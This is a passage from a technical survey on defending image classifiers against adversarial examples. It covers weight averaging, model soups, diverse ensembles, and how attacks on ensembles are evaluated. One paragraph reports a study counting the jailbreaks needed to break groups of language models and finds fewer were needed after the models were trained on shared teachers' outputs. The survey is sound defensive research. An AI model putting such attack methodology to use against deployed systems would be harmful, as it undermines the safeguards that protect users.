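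Weight averaging leaves only one network to attack. Hwang and colleagues compute the attack on its current weights and, at the end of each epoch, replace those weights with their average over the last four epochs. Each epoch therefore starts from the averaged model, and the attacks made during that epoch suit the current weights and, approximately, the average. The paper describes a plain mean over the last 1,564 updates, but its pseudocode computes a moving average with $\alpha \approx 0.9994$, much like Pan's.

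On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 52.8% to 58.2% for a ResNet-18 and from 56.2% to 60.6% for a WRN-28-10. Not all of this gain comes from averaging, because the method also makes misclassified training images three times as likely to appear in the next epoch. Under PGD-10, averaging without this resampling raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 53.0% to 56.1%, and adding the resampling raised it to 58.6%. Hwang and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate by four, which may account for part of the increase to 56.1%.

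They didn't use AutoAttack, and methods that emphasise hard examples can look much more robust under PGD than they are. In *Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* (Wang and Wang, 2022), GAIRAT, which gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary, scores 54.8% under PGD-20 but only 31.3% under AutoAttack.

### SEAT and its comparison with prediction ensembles

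Wang and Wang's own method, SEAT, keeps a moving average of the weights throughout adversarial training. If the average started from the network's random initial weights and used a fixed $\alpha = 0.9995$, those weights would still make up 37% of it after 2,000 updates. SEAT therefore uses a smaller coefficient at first, replacing $\alpha$ with $\min\big(\alpha, t/(t+c)\big)$ at update $t$, where $c$ is a constant.

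The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. MART and FAT are other variants of adversarial training. MART puts more emphasis on images that the network misclassifies, and FAT uses gentler attacks:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.3% | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| FAT | 87.7% | 46.7% | 43.1% |
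| GAIRAT | 83.4% | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| TRADES | 83.9% | 54.3% | 48.2% |
| MART | 83.1% | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| Prediction ensemble of these four variants | 85.4% | 55.2% | 46.2% |
| Prediction ensemble of five TRADES models | 83.6% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| SEAT | 83.7% | 56.0% | 51.3% |

SEAT was almost seven points more accurate under AutoAttack than plain adversarial training, and it added only one minute to a training time of 272 minutes. Accuracy rose from 48.2% to 55.7% with a larger network, WRN-32-10, and from 23.9% to 27.9% with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

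The AutoAttack figures are slightly inconsistent. An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if the model still classifies it correctly after every attack in the set, so accuracy under AutoAttack can't exceed accuracy under any one of those attacks. But SEAT scored 51.3% under AutoAttack and 50.9% under one of its components, a targeted version of PGD. The true AutoAttack accuracy is probably at most 50.9%, which hardly changes the comparison.

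SEAT also beat both prediction ensembles, but this doesn't show that averaging weights is better than averaging outputs. The first ensemble combined models from four training methods and gave 30% of the vote to FAT and GAIRAT, the two weakest under AutoAttack. It did worse than TRADES or MART alone. The second combined five TRADES models with different settings for the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Neither used checkpoints from SEAT's run, so both ensembles differed from SEAT in how their models were trained as well as in how they were combined. A fair test would average the outputs of SEAT's own checkpoints, weighting each checkpoint as SEAT does. According to the derivation above, that ensemble should do about as well as SEAT if the checkpoints are close enough.

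Wang and Wang's Theorem 1 compares SEAT with an ensemble of all the checkpoints. The difference is second-order exactly when the ensemble uses SEAT's own weights, $\beta_t = (1-\alpha)\alpha^{T-t}$ for every checkpoint but the first. This is the cancellation derived above. SEAT therefore stays close to one particular ensemble, the one that gives recent checkpoints the most weight. Wang and Wang instead conclude from the theorem that SEAT's predictions stay away from those of an ensemble, and they treat the distance as an advantage.

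To first order, SEAT differs from an ensemble that counts all checkpoints equally by $(\bar\theta - \tilde\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f$, where $\bar\theta$ is the plain mean of the checkpoints' weights and $\tilde\theta$ is SEAT's weighted average. This difference arises because SEAT counts some checkpoints more than others, and it would also appear between two prediction ensembles with different coefficients $\beta_t$. The size of the difference does not show which model is more robust.

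The "exactly when" is also too strong, because the theorem assumes only that the checkpoints are all different. If three of them lie on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, their mean is 1 with equal weights and also with weights ½, 0 and ½. A few thousand checkpoints of a network with millions of parameters are unlikely to line up like this, so the flaw matters little in practice.

### Late checkpoints grow alike

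SEAT's result depends on how the learning rate falls. Adversarial training usually cuts the rate in sudden steps, and Wang and Wang found that SEAT scored only 45.9% under AutoAttack with such a schedule. Their best results came from gradual schedules: 51.3% with a piecewise linear schedule, 50.5% with a cosine schedule and 51.4% with a cyclic one.

Plain adversarial training, at 44.4%, apparently used the stepped schedule. On that schedule, averaging therefore added about 1.5 points, almost the same as in Gowal and colleagues' experiment. The other five or so points appeared only when the schedule changed too. Wang and Wang don't report plain adversarial training with a gradual schedule, but Rice and colleagues found that smoother schedules lowered peak robustness, so the extra gain probably comes from combining averaging with a gradual schedule.

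Wang and Wang attribute the effect to what they call homogenisation. For each epoch, they compared the network's outputs with those from several preceding epochs and recorded the smallest difference. This difference shrank during training, and shrank further after each cut in the learning rate, at about epochs 76, 91 and 111. If recent checkpoints all give nearly the same outputs, averaging them produces nearly the same model as the latest checkpoint, so it brings little or no improvement.

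A simple model shows why the learning rate has this effect. Suppose one weight sits in a valley where the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, and each gradient carries random noise with variance $s^2$ because it comes from a small batch. With learning rate $\eta$, the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta(h\theta + \text{noise})$. The weight never settles, and its variance around the bottom of the valley levels off at

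$$V = \frac{\eta s^2}{h(2 - \eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{2h}$$

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts the variance to about a tenth, so the checkpoints move closer together. Averaging over a long enough period removes most of this noise without lowering the learning rate. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) uses a continuous version of this model, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, to describe the end of ordinary training. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) cites earlier work that found averaging equivalent to lowering the learning rate.

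This suggests why averaging might be especially useful in adversarial training. Lowering the learning rate reduces noise, but on CIFAR-10 robustness usually starts to decline slowly soon after the first sharp drop in the rate. Averaging reduces noise while the rate is still fairly high, so it may bring much of the same benefit with less overfitting. Wang and Wang argue that a stepped schedule hurts SEAT because it brings SEAT's predictions close to those of an ensemble. This is less convincing, because when all the checkpoints are alike, the average and the ensemble both resemble the latest checkpoint, and the problem is that the latest checkpoint has overfitted.

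Averaging more checkpoints isn't necessarily better. In ordinary training, *SeWA* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) learns which late checkpoints to include and reports that a few are enough.

### Taking the median instead

If the late checkpoints have overfitted, a moving average of the weights gradually overfits too. *MEAT* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes the median of each weight across the saved checkpoints. If five checkpoints give one weight the values 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.90, the mean is 0.42 but the median is 0.31. Hu and colleagues argue that overfitting produces extreme values like 0.90, which affect the median much less than the mean.

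They trained a WRN-34-10 for 120 epochs and collected weights from epoch 60 onwards. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and the last checkpoint. IDBH is a form of data augmentation designed to reduce robust overfitting:

| Method | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, last | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.6% | 42.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
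| Weight averaging | 52.8% | 49.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% |
| SEAT | 54.8% | 48.0% | 29.7% | 22.1% |
| MEAT | 55.2% | 54.3% | 30.6% | 27.4% |
| Weight averaging with IDBH | 55.7% | 55.7% | 30.9% | 31.0% |

On CIFAR-10, MEAT lost one point by the end of training, while weight averaging lost three and SEAT lost seven. On CIFAR-100, MEAT lost 3.2 points, barely less than weight averaging's 3.6. Weight averaging with better data augmentation lost nothing on either dataset and peaked slightly higher than MEAT alone. Adding IDBH to MEAT raised its best result on CIFAR-10 to 56.1%.

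Hu and colleagues attribute SEAT's steep decline to its moving average, which gives the most weight to the latest and most overfitted checkpoints. They say ordinary weight averaging counts all checkpoints equally, but elsewhere they define it by the same moving-average formula, with a fixed decay rate. If they ran it that way, it also favoured recent checkpoints, and the difference from SEAT must come from the value of $\alpha$ or from other settings.

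It is also unclear whether the median itself explains MEAT's success. A median protects against isolated extreme values. If a weight instead drifts steadily from 0 to 1 over 60 epochs, its median and its plain mean are both 0.5, while a moving average over the last few epochs is close to 1. MEAT might do well simply because it includes older checkpoints. An equally weighted mean of the same checkpoints would be the right control.

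The median also has drawbacks. Because it isn't a weighted mean, the first-order terms in the derivation may not cancel, and the result may not resemble an ensemble of the checkpoints. An exact median also requires storing the weights of every checkpoint, whereas a moving average needs only one extra copy. Sixty copies of a network with 36 million weights, the size of a WRN-28-10, take up about 8.6 gigabytes.

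Part of the seven-point gain that Hu and colleagues found from weight averaging may be due to a weak starting point. Their plain adversarially trained network scored 45.6%, five points below Gowal and colleagues' baseline, although it was the larger of the two.

### The average during a sudden collapse

A moving average of the weights can also stay robust after the ordinary weights suddenly lose their robustness in single-step training. In the run that Pan followed closely, the average kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% while the ordinary weights collapsed. Pan also looked at 11 CIFAR-10 runs from the *FastAT Benchmark* in which the ordinary weights collapsed. The average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of these runs and had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven.

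The average survives a collapse partly because it lags behind the current weights. With $\alpha = 0.9995$, weights from the 100 batches after a collapse make up only 5% of the average. After five epochs, the weights since the collapse would make up 63%, so the lag can't explain an average that survives much longer.

Pan proposes that the weights drift at random in directions that don't affect the training loss, and that averaging cancels this drift. The supporting proposition isn't quite right, because the running mean of a random walk also drifts. The proposition states that the squared displacement of the weights grows in proportion to the number of updates $T$, as in a random walk, while that of their average shrinks as $1/T$. For a random walk, the squared displacement of the average actually grows as about $T/3$. Averaging would cancel the drift only if something kept pulling the weights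 back, and Pan's training method adds penalties to do this. In plain FGSM training, the drift has a consistent direction, and the average eventually follows it.

### Averaging separately fine-tuned robust models

Defenders can also average the weights of models from different training runs if the runs start from the same trained network. *Model soups* (2022) introduced this approach to improve ordinary accuracy, averaging several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. These versions tend to lie in the same low-loss region, although a high learning rate can move one outside it.

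Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, combined models with different kinds of robustness. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, then fine-tuned copies for ten epochs against $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ perturbations. The starting model had to be robust already, because short fine-tuning doesn't work well from an ordinary one. They then mixed the weights of the original and a fine-tuned copy:

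$$\theta = w\,\theta_\infty + (1-w)\,\theta_{\infty\to 2}$$

Changing $w$ gradually shifts the balance from one kind of robustness to the other without further training. Some mixtures beat both original models. On CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ robustness was highest at $w = 0.9$, so a small share of $\ell_2$ training helped even against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On ImageNet, the best $w$ was above 1, which means moving the weights away from the $\ell_2$ model. These best values seem to come from the paper's test results, so luck may account for some of the advantage.

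Averaging was less effective when one model had to be robust to all three kinds of perturbation at once. The best mixture of three models achieved this on 42.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47.2% for a model trained on all three kinds together.

The runs have to share a starting point, as the sign-flip example suggests. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports that averaging an ordinary network with an independently trained robust one fails. It proposes training one network with two sets of adapters (small groups of extra weights), one for clean images and one for adversarial images. Both kinds of image use the same remaining weights, so averaging affects only the adapters. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models that classify text.

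More recent work on merging often uses "robust" in another sense. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) tests fine-tuned image classifiers on unusual pictures, such as sketches, with no attacker involved. A plain average of two fine-tuned models scored 43.6% on these pictures, compared with about 41% for each model alone and 47.2% for the pretrained model they came from.

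### What current methods do

Weight averaging has become routine in robust training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained many CIFAR-10 models to find out how robustness grows with model size and data. It used weight averaging with $\alpha = 0.995$, alongside TRADES, smoothed labels and large numbers of artificial images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, count that study among several that follow the same basic recipe, which they call the state of the art. They explain its success mainly by the artificial images, which come from diffusion models (these turn random noise into pictures).

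Averaging probably contributes less in this setting than it did in SEAT. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, adding 500,000 extra images halved its benefit. In the 2024 scaling study, the models used to measure the trends saw each training image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise individual images and there was less overfitting for averaging to offset.

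## Combining the predictions of robust models

A prediction ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Unlike weight averaging, it also works for models with different architectures or unrelated training runs. Whether the ensemble is more robust than its members depends on whether a single perturbation can fool enough of them at once.

### Averaging, voting and choosing at random

In the toy example, checkpoints A and B compute linear scores, so averaging their scores gives the same result as averaging their weights. Each checkpoint is fooled by the attack designed against it, but their average score never drops below 0.2.

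No allowed perturbation fools both checkpoints. Their clean scores, 2.2 and 0.6, add up to 2.8, so pushing both to zero or below means lowering the sum by at least 2.8. The summed weights are (2, 4, 0, 0), so changing each coordinate by up to 0.4 lowers the sum by at most $0.4 \times 6 = 2.4$. By contrast, A's perturbation fools both A and its near neighbour A′.

Instead of averaging, an ensemble can take a majority vote or pick one member at random for each query. The table compares these methods for several groups of checkpoints, including the robust checkpoint C:

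| Members | Lowest average score | Majority vote under the worst attack | Attacker's best chance against a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.2 | Tie | 50% |
| A, A′ | −0.55 | Wrong | 100% |
| A, A′, B | −0.03 | Wrong | 67% |
| A, B, C | 0.23 | Correct | 33% |

Adding A′ to A and B makes the ensemble worse. A's perturbation now fools two of the three members, so the majority vote is wrong. Averaging the scores (−0.6, −0.5 and 1.0) also gives the wrong prediction, since the result is just below zero. An ensemble of many checkpoints can have the same problem if most of them come from one stretch of training.

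Random choice looks weakest here, because an attacker who can try again will soon get the vulnerable member. Against A and B, at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time. However, random choice stops one overconfident member from dominating. If all of B's weights were five times larger, its answers would stay the same and still no perturbation would fool both checkpoints. But the plain average would fall from 2.6 to −4.2 under B's own attack, while a random choice would be right half the time.

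Giving the enlarged B a fifth of A's weight makes the average robust again. If the scores are linear and no single perturbation fools all the members, the minimax theorem guarantees that some weighted average resists every attack. Real networks aren't linear, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Ensembles of real networks usually average probabilities instead of raw scores, which limits how far one member can dominate but doesn't prevent it.

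### How similar members limit the gain

The cosine between the members' input gradients gives a rough estimate of how much averaging can help. Suppose $N$ members have gradients of the same length $g$, with an average cosine of $c$ between pairs. Squaring the sum of the gradients gives $N$ terms of $g^2$ and $N(N-1)$ terms that average $cg^2$, so the ensemble's gradient has length

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i\Big\| = g\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}}$$

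For A and B, the cosine is −3/13, and the formula correctly gives 0.62 times the length of either gradient. As $N$ grows, the factor approaches $\sqrt{c}$, so extra members help less and less.

The 2024 study of text classifiers found that perturbations from successive epochs had cosines of roughly 0.54 to 0.94. The table shows the length of the ensemble's gradient, relative to one member's, if every pair of members were that similar:

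| Average cosine | 2 members | 5 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0 |

If the members are equally confident in the right answer, a shorter gradient means that the attacker needs a proportionally larger perturbation. With a cosine of 0.94 between the members' gradients, even an unlimited number of members would force the attacker to enlarge the perturbation by only 3%, compared with 36% at a cosine of 0.54. These are only first estimates because they ignore curvature.

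### Do robust models share their weaknesses?

The CIFAR-10 experiments by Mądry and colleagues suggest that pairs of independently trained robust networks fall between the pair A and A′ and the pair A and B. PGD training protected networks very well against attacks from naturally trained sources, but under attacks from PGD-trained sources, the PGD-trained targets classified fewer images correctly than the naturally trained ones did.

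Part of this exception comes from clean accuracy, because PGD-trained networks also misclassify more images without any attack. The table shows how many percentage points the targets lost under PGD-7 examples from PGD-trained sources. The simple network is an ordinary ResNet, and the wide one has layers ten times as wide:

| Source and target | Naturally trained target: accuracy | Points lost | PGD-trained target: accuracy | Points lost |
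|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to simple | 71.8% | 20.9 | 57.7% | 21.7 |
| Wide to wide | 79.7% | 15.5 | 64.2% | 23.1 |
| Wide to simple | 75.6% | 17.1 | 65.2% | 14.2 |
| Simple to wide | 79.1% | 16.1 | 72.1% | 15.2 |

The PGD-trained target was at a clear disadvantage only with the two wide networks. When the source and target had different architectures, it lost slightly less accuracy than the naturally trained target.

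An attack from a copy with the same architecture did 62% to 67% as much damage to the PGD-trained target as a direct attack, and one from the other architecture did 41% to 44% as much. Attacks transferred between naturally trained copies did almost as much damage as direct attacks. Robust networks therefore seem to share a large part of their weaknesses, but less than ordinary networks do.

*Defense That Attacks* seems to find the opposite, with the strongest transfer of all between adversarially trained models. It used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The researchers made adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet photographs with MIG, an attack that averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness levels and adds momentum. The table shows the targets' average accuracy:

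| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

On average, the adversarially trained targets classified 64.3% of the clean images correctly, and the standard targets 78.3%. From these baselines, attacks from adversarially trained sources lowered accuracy by almost the same amount in both groups, 51.2 points for the adversarially trained targets and 51.7 for the standard ones. The robust targets lost a larger share of their accuracy, so whether they are the most affected depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of clean accuracy.

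The attack also used a much larger perturbation bound, $\epsilon = 16/255$, than the 2/255 the targets had trained with. Direct PGD-20 attacks at 5/255 already left the adversarially trained networks with 3% to 13% accuracy. At 16/255 these networks had practically no robustness, so their accuracy depended mainly on whether the perturbation's direction also harmed them.

Mądry and colleagues attacked with perturbations of the size used in training, and at that size the targets could still resist many perturbations in any direction. The two studies are therefore compatible, because robust models can have quite similar weak directions and still limit transferred attacks if the perturbations are no larger than those used in training.

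The 2025 study attributes the similarity to robust models relying on whole objects. In a photograph of an ostrich, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard network relied more on the feathers and background. This difference would explain why different architectures converge, though one photograph can only illustrate the idea. Mixing architectures still reduced transfer somewhat. Accuracy averaged 9.0% on adversarial examples transferred between adversarially trained convolutional networks, compared with 19.3% on examples transferred from these networks to a transformer and 23.8% on examples transferred from a transformer to them.

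Mądry and colleagues also compared gradient directions on MNIST, where adversarial training made the gradients of two networks much less alike. This difference may overstate the networks' diversity, because they were trained on FGSM examples. If that training masked their gradients, the directions may differ even when the networks have the same weaknesses.

### Counting the attacks needed to break a whole group

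Pairwise transfer doesn't show whether one perturbation can fool most of a group. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) defines a score as the smallest number of perturbations of an input that together fool a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. If the chosen share is the whole group, two models score 0.5 when one perturbation can fool both and 1 when each needs its own.

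The measure applies directly to majority voting. A single perturbation that fools just over half of the members can defeat the vote. If fooling that many members takes two or more perturbations, the correct answer keeps at least half of the votes against any single perturbation.

In one experiment, the researchers trained three groups of digit classifiers on MNIST. Models in the first group differed only in starting weights, those in the second also in training data and settings, and those in the third in architecture as well. The third group needed clearly more distinct attacks at $\epsilon = 0.05$. But the score is set to 1 when no set of attacks reaches the chosen share, so models that are hard to fool individually can make a group look diverse. The third group included convolutional networks, so differences in individual robustness may explain part of its advantage.

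A second experiment deals with this problem better. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 classifiers from the most diverse group and continued training them on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher network. Afterwards, it took fewer attacks to fool 85% of the classifiers, although each classifier was about as easy to fool as before.

Language models showed a similar pattern. In a group of eight models from five developers, the average number of jailbreaks needed to break every model fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and to 3.8 after further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers. In a group of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

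These estimates come from a greedy search that looks for the attack that breaks the most models, then repeats this on the remaining models. It can miss a better combination, so the counts are upper limits. The study also doesn't test adversarial training as a shared influence. Still, if a common teacher can align the weaknesses of separate models, checkpoints from one run, which share nearly everything, are unlikely to be diverse.

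### Training the members to differ

Researchers can also train the members of an ensemble to be diverse. ADP, one of the defences that Li and colleagues attacked with checkpoints, encourages members to score the wrong classes differently. For a photograph of a cat, all members should rank "cat" first, but one might rank "dog" second and another "frog". This is meant to prevent a small push towards one wrong answer from working on every member.

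Another of those defences, GAL (also known as diversity training), penalises a high cosine between the members' input gradients, and so targets the quantity in the formula above. Two members' gradients can in principle point in opposite directions, but the average cosine among $N$ members can't go below $-1/(N-1)$, which is −1/2 for three members, because the squared length of the summed gradients can't be negative. In larger ensembles, the gradients can therefore be little better than at right angles on average.

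Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) report in *LOTOS* that making each member of an ensemble more robust can reduce the ensemble's diversity. They limited how much any layer of a network can stretch its input, which caps the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. A lower cap made individual ResNet-18s more robust on average, but raised the transfer rate among the three networks in each ensemble. The transfer rate counted only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the source network after it, so errors on clean images can't explain the rise.

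Their theoretical argument for this is weak. If neither network's loss can change by more than $L\epsilon$ under an attack, then the gap between the two losses can grow by at most $2L\epsilon$:

$$|R_F(x+\delta) - R_G(x+\delta)| \le 2L\epsilon + |R_F(x) - R_G(x)|$$

Here $R_F$ and $R_G$ are the losses of the two networks and $\delta$ is the perturbation made on one of them. A small $L$ forces the losses to stay close, but they could stay close because the perturbation fools neither network, so the inequality doesn't show that a perturbation which fools one is more likely to fool the other.

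Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that tighter limits leave the networks less room to differ. Selection could also explain the higher transfer rate, even if the gradients were no better aligned. As networks become more robust, the images that still fool the source are increasingly the difficult ones, which are likely to be difficult for the target as well. For an ensemble, the number of images on which both members fail matters more than the transfer rate, and that number can fall while the rate rises.

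LOTOS is designed to keep the members different while limiting how much each layer can amplify its input. It finds the input directions that a layer of one network amplifies most and feeds them to the corresponding layer of the other network. If the second layer amplifies them too, the training loss increases. In the toy example, where each checkpoint is a single layer, the basic penalty is 1.7 for A and B but 6.9 for A and A′, so training would push A′ away from A.

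LOTOS raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points under attacks computed on other models. Adding it to earlier ensemble methods raised their accuracy by up to 10.7 points. An ensemble is easier to defend when the attacker can't see it, and these gains don't necessarily carry over to attacks computed on the ensemble itself.

### Members that fall to direct attacks

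Low transfer between members isn't enough if each one is too weak. Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, compared ensembles of two adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. The middle columns average over the two members, and the last one gives the share of images on which an attack on the ensemble fooled both:

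| Ensemble | Accuracy of the ensemble | Members under their own attack | Members under each other's attack | Both members wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 42.9% | 32.1% | 61.7% | 49.5% |
| Each member trained on its own attacks | 43.3% | 40.4% | 58.5% | 50.3% |
| Bui and colleagues' method | 45.5% | 41.6% | 58.4% | 49.5% |

ADP's members did best against attacks made on each other but worst against attacks made on themselves, and their ensemble came last. An attack on the ensemble fooled both members on half of the images, whichever method had trained them. The 2.6-point gap between ADP and the best method comes entirely from images where only one member was wrong. The wrong member outweighed the right one on 7.6% of all images with ADP and 5.0% with the best method.

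The middle row gives a baseline for ordinary adversarial training. Two members that trained only on their own attacks reached 40.4% separately and 43.3% together, so combining them added about three points.

Bui and colleagues conclude that an ensemble can't be secure unless its members withstand direct attacks. A and B are a counterexample, since both fall to direct attacks but their average resists every perturbation. The conclusion may still be good practical advice, because getting members to fully cancel each other's weaknesses is much harder with real networks, and ADP didn't manage it.

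Their own method trains each member on its own adversarial examples and then decides what to do with those of the other member. Let $x_2$ be an example made on the second network, and $p$ the probability that the first network gives to the correct class for $x_2$. With $C$ for the classification loss and $H$ for the entropy (how evenly the network spreads its probabilities), the first network minimises

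$$C(f_1(x)) + C(f_1(x_1)) + \lambda_{1}\,p\,C(f_1(x_2)) - \lambda_{2}\,(1-p)\,H(f_1(x_2))$$

If the first network already resists $x_2$, the third term trains it to keep doing so. If $x_2$ fools the network, the last term trains it to spread its probabilities evenly, so that it doesn't outweigh a member that gives the right answer. The factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two terms.

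A variant of the method drops the third term and strengthens the last one. The members then become uncertain on attacked images, so their uncertainty can be used to detect attacks. A random attacked image had higher uncertainty than a random clean one about 93% of the time, even at $\epsilon = 1/255$. But these attacks were designed only to cause a wrong answer. An attacker who knows about the detection method could also try to make the members confident.

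### Training the ensemble as one model

An alternative is to train the whole ensemble as a single network, using attacks against its averaged output. The attacks in training then match those in use, but only the average has to resist them, so individual members can stay fragile as long as their errors cancel out, much as those of A and B do.

Of the two-member ensembles, the one trained as a single model had the least transfer between its members on Bui and colleagues' measure. Both members were right on only 24.0% of attacked images, compared with 39.9% for Bui and colleagues' method. The ensemble gained little from the low transfer, which fits the dilemma Hwang and colleagues described, where attacks on a whole ensemble are too weak to train its members well.

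The next table gives results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$:

| Training method | Members | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1 | 75.7% | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| Ensemble trained as one model | 2 | 76.0% | 39.7% | 25.0% |
| ADP | 2 | 75.9% | 42.2% | 24.4% |
| Bui and colleagues' method | 2 | 76.0% | 44.7% | 29.9% |
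| Ensemble trained as one model | 3 | 76.7% | 40.8% | 25.5% |
| ADP | 3 | 76.6% | 43.9% | 28.1% |
| Bui and colleagues' method | 3 | 75.7% | 46.8% | 31.9% |

Every ensemble beats the single network under PGD, but the ensemble trained as one model shows no gain under AutoAttack beyond the sampling error, which is about 1.4 points because Bui and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 images. Two-member ADP also loses its lead under AutoAttack. The single network's accuracy was 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The gap was only four points in Wang and Wang's results for plain adversarial training, so PGD probably overstated the robustness of all of these models.

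### Snapshot ensembles

A snapshot ensemble takes its members from a single training run. The learning rate repeatedly falls close to zero and jumps back up, and the trainer saves a checkpoint at each low point. Averaging the outputs of these checkpoints gives an ensemble while training only one network, although running it takes as much computation as running any other ensemble of the same size.

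Snapshots from ordinary training are unlikely to make a robust ensemble. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks transferred almost completely between ordinary networks trained independently, and snapshots from one run have even more in common because they share starting weights and early training. Li and colleagues' checkpoint attack would also be an obvious way to attack a snapshot ensemble.

A snapshot ensemble can look much more robust than a single network if the tester attacks only the final snapshot or uses a weak attack such as FGSM. The other snapshots may correctly classify some of the images that fool the final one, which raises accuracy, perhaps by a lot. But the gain measures how poorly that particular attack transfers. An attacker with access to all the snapshots would compute a new perturbation that works on their average prediction.

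Snapshots from an adversarial training run are a better starting point for an ensemble because each one is somewhat robust. But running each snapshot and combining the predictions is worthwhile only if their weights are too far apart for a single model with the averaged weights to give nearly the same predictions. Raising the learning rate between snapshots should move them further apart, though it may not give them different weaknesses.

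### Attacking the whole ensemble

The way an ensemble combines its members' predictions can itself make the ensemble look robust. For example, the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence had a reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained it with the released code, and their attacks reduced its accuracy to about 11% and 14%, respectively, at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

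The defence uses a single network rather than an ensemble of checkpoints. It feeds the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, attaches a small classifier to each of several layers, and combines the classifiers' scores with an operation called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts each classifier's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the classifiers from all the scores for that class. It then uses the third-highest resulting score for each class, so that one or two fooled classifiers can't decide the answer.

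This makes life difficult for gradient attacks. The third-highest score comes from a single classifier, and which one it is can change at every step, so the gradient probably reflects only a small part of the ensemble. The random noise makes it less reliable still. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues dealt with these obstacles one at a time, using 100 test images from each dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
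|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a version that averages the scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The third attack transfers perturbations from one way of combining the classifiers to another. The researchers replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations against that version and tried them on the real defence. These did much more damage than perturbations computed from the defence's own gradients, a clear sign that those gradients obscured its weaknesses.

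The same approach works for other ensembles. A majority vote has no useful gradient, because small changes in the members' scores don't affect the count until a member's predicted class changes. An attacker can use the members' average loss instead. If the ensemble picks a member at random, the attacker can average the gradients over all the members, since a perturbation has to work whichever member is picked. Robust accuracy for an ensemble means little unless it was measured against such attacks.

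A further check revealed the problem before anyone had built a stronger attack. The researchers replaced the network's last layer with one that guaranteed every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation found one for only 60% of the images, so it was evidently too weak to trust.

Attacks can contain mistakes too. The first version of this re-evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's result instead of the original image, so the total change could grow with each attack. The perturbations ended up ten times larger than allowed. One of the defence's inventors found the bug. Attacks that build up a perturbation over several checkpoints, as Zheng and colleagues' does, could easily have the same bug. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

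### What the extra members cost

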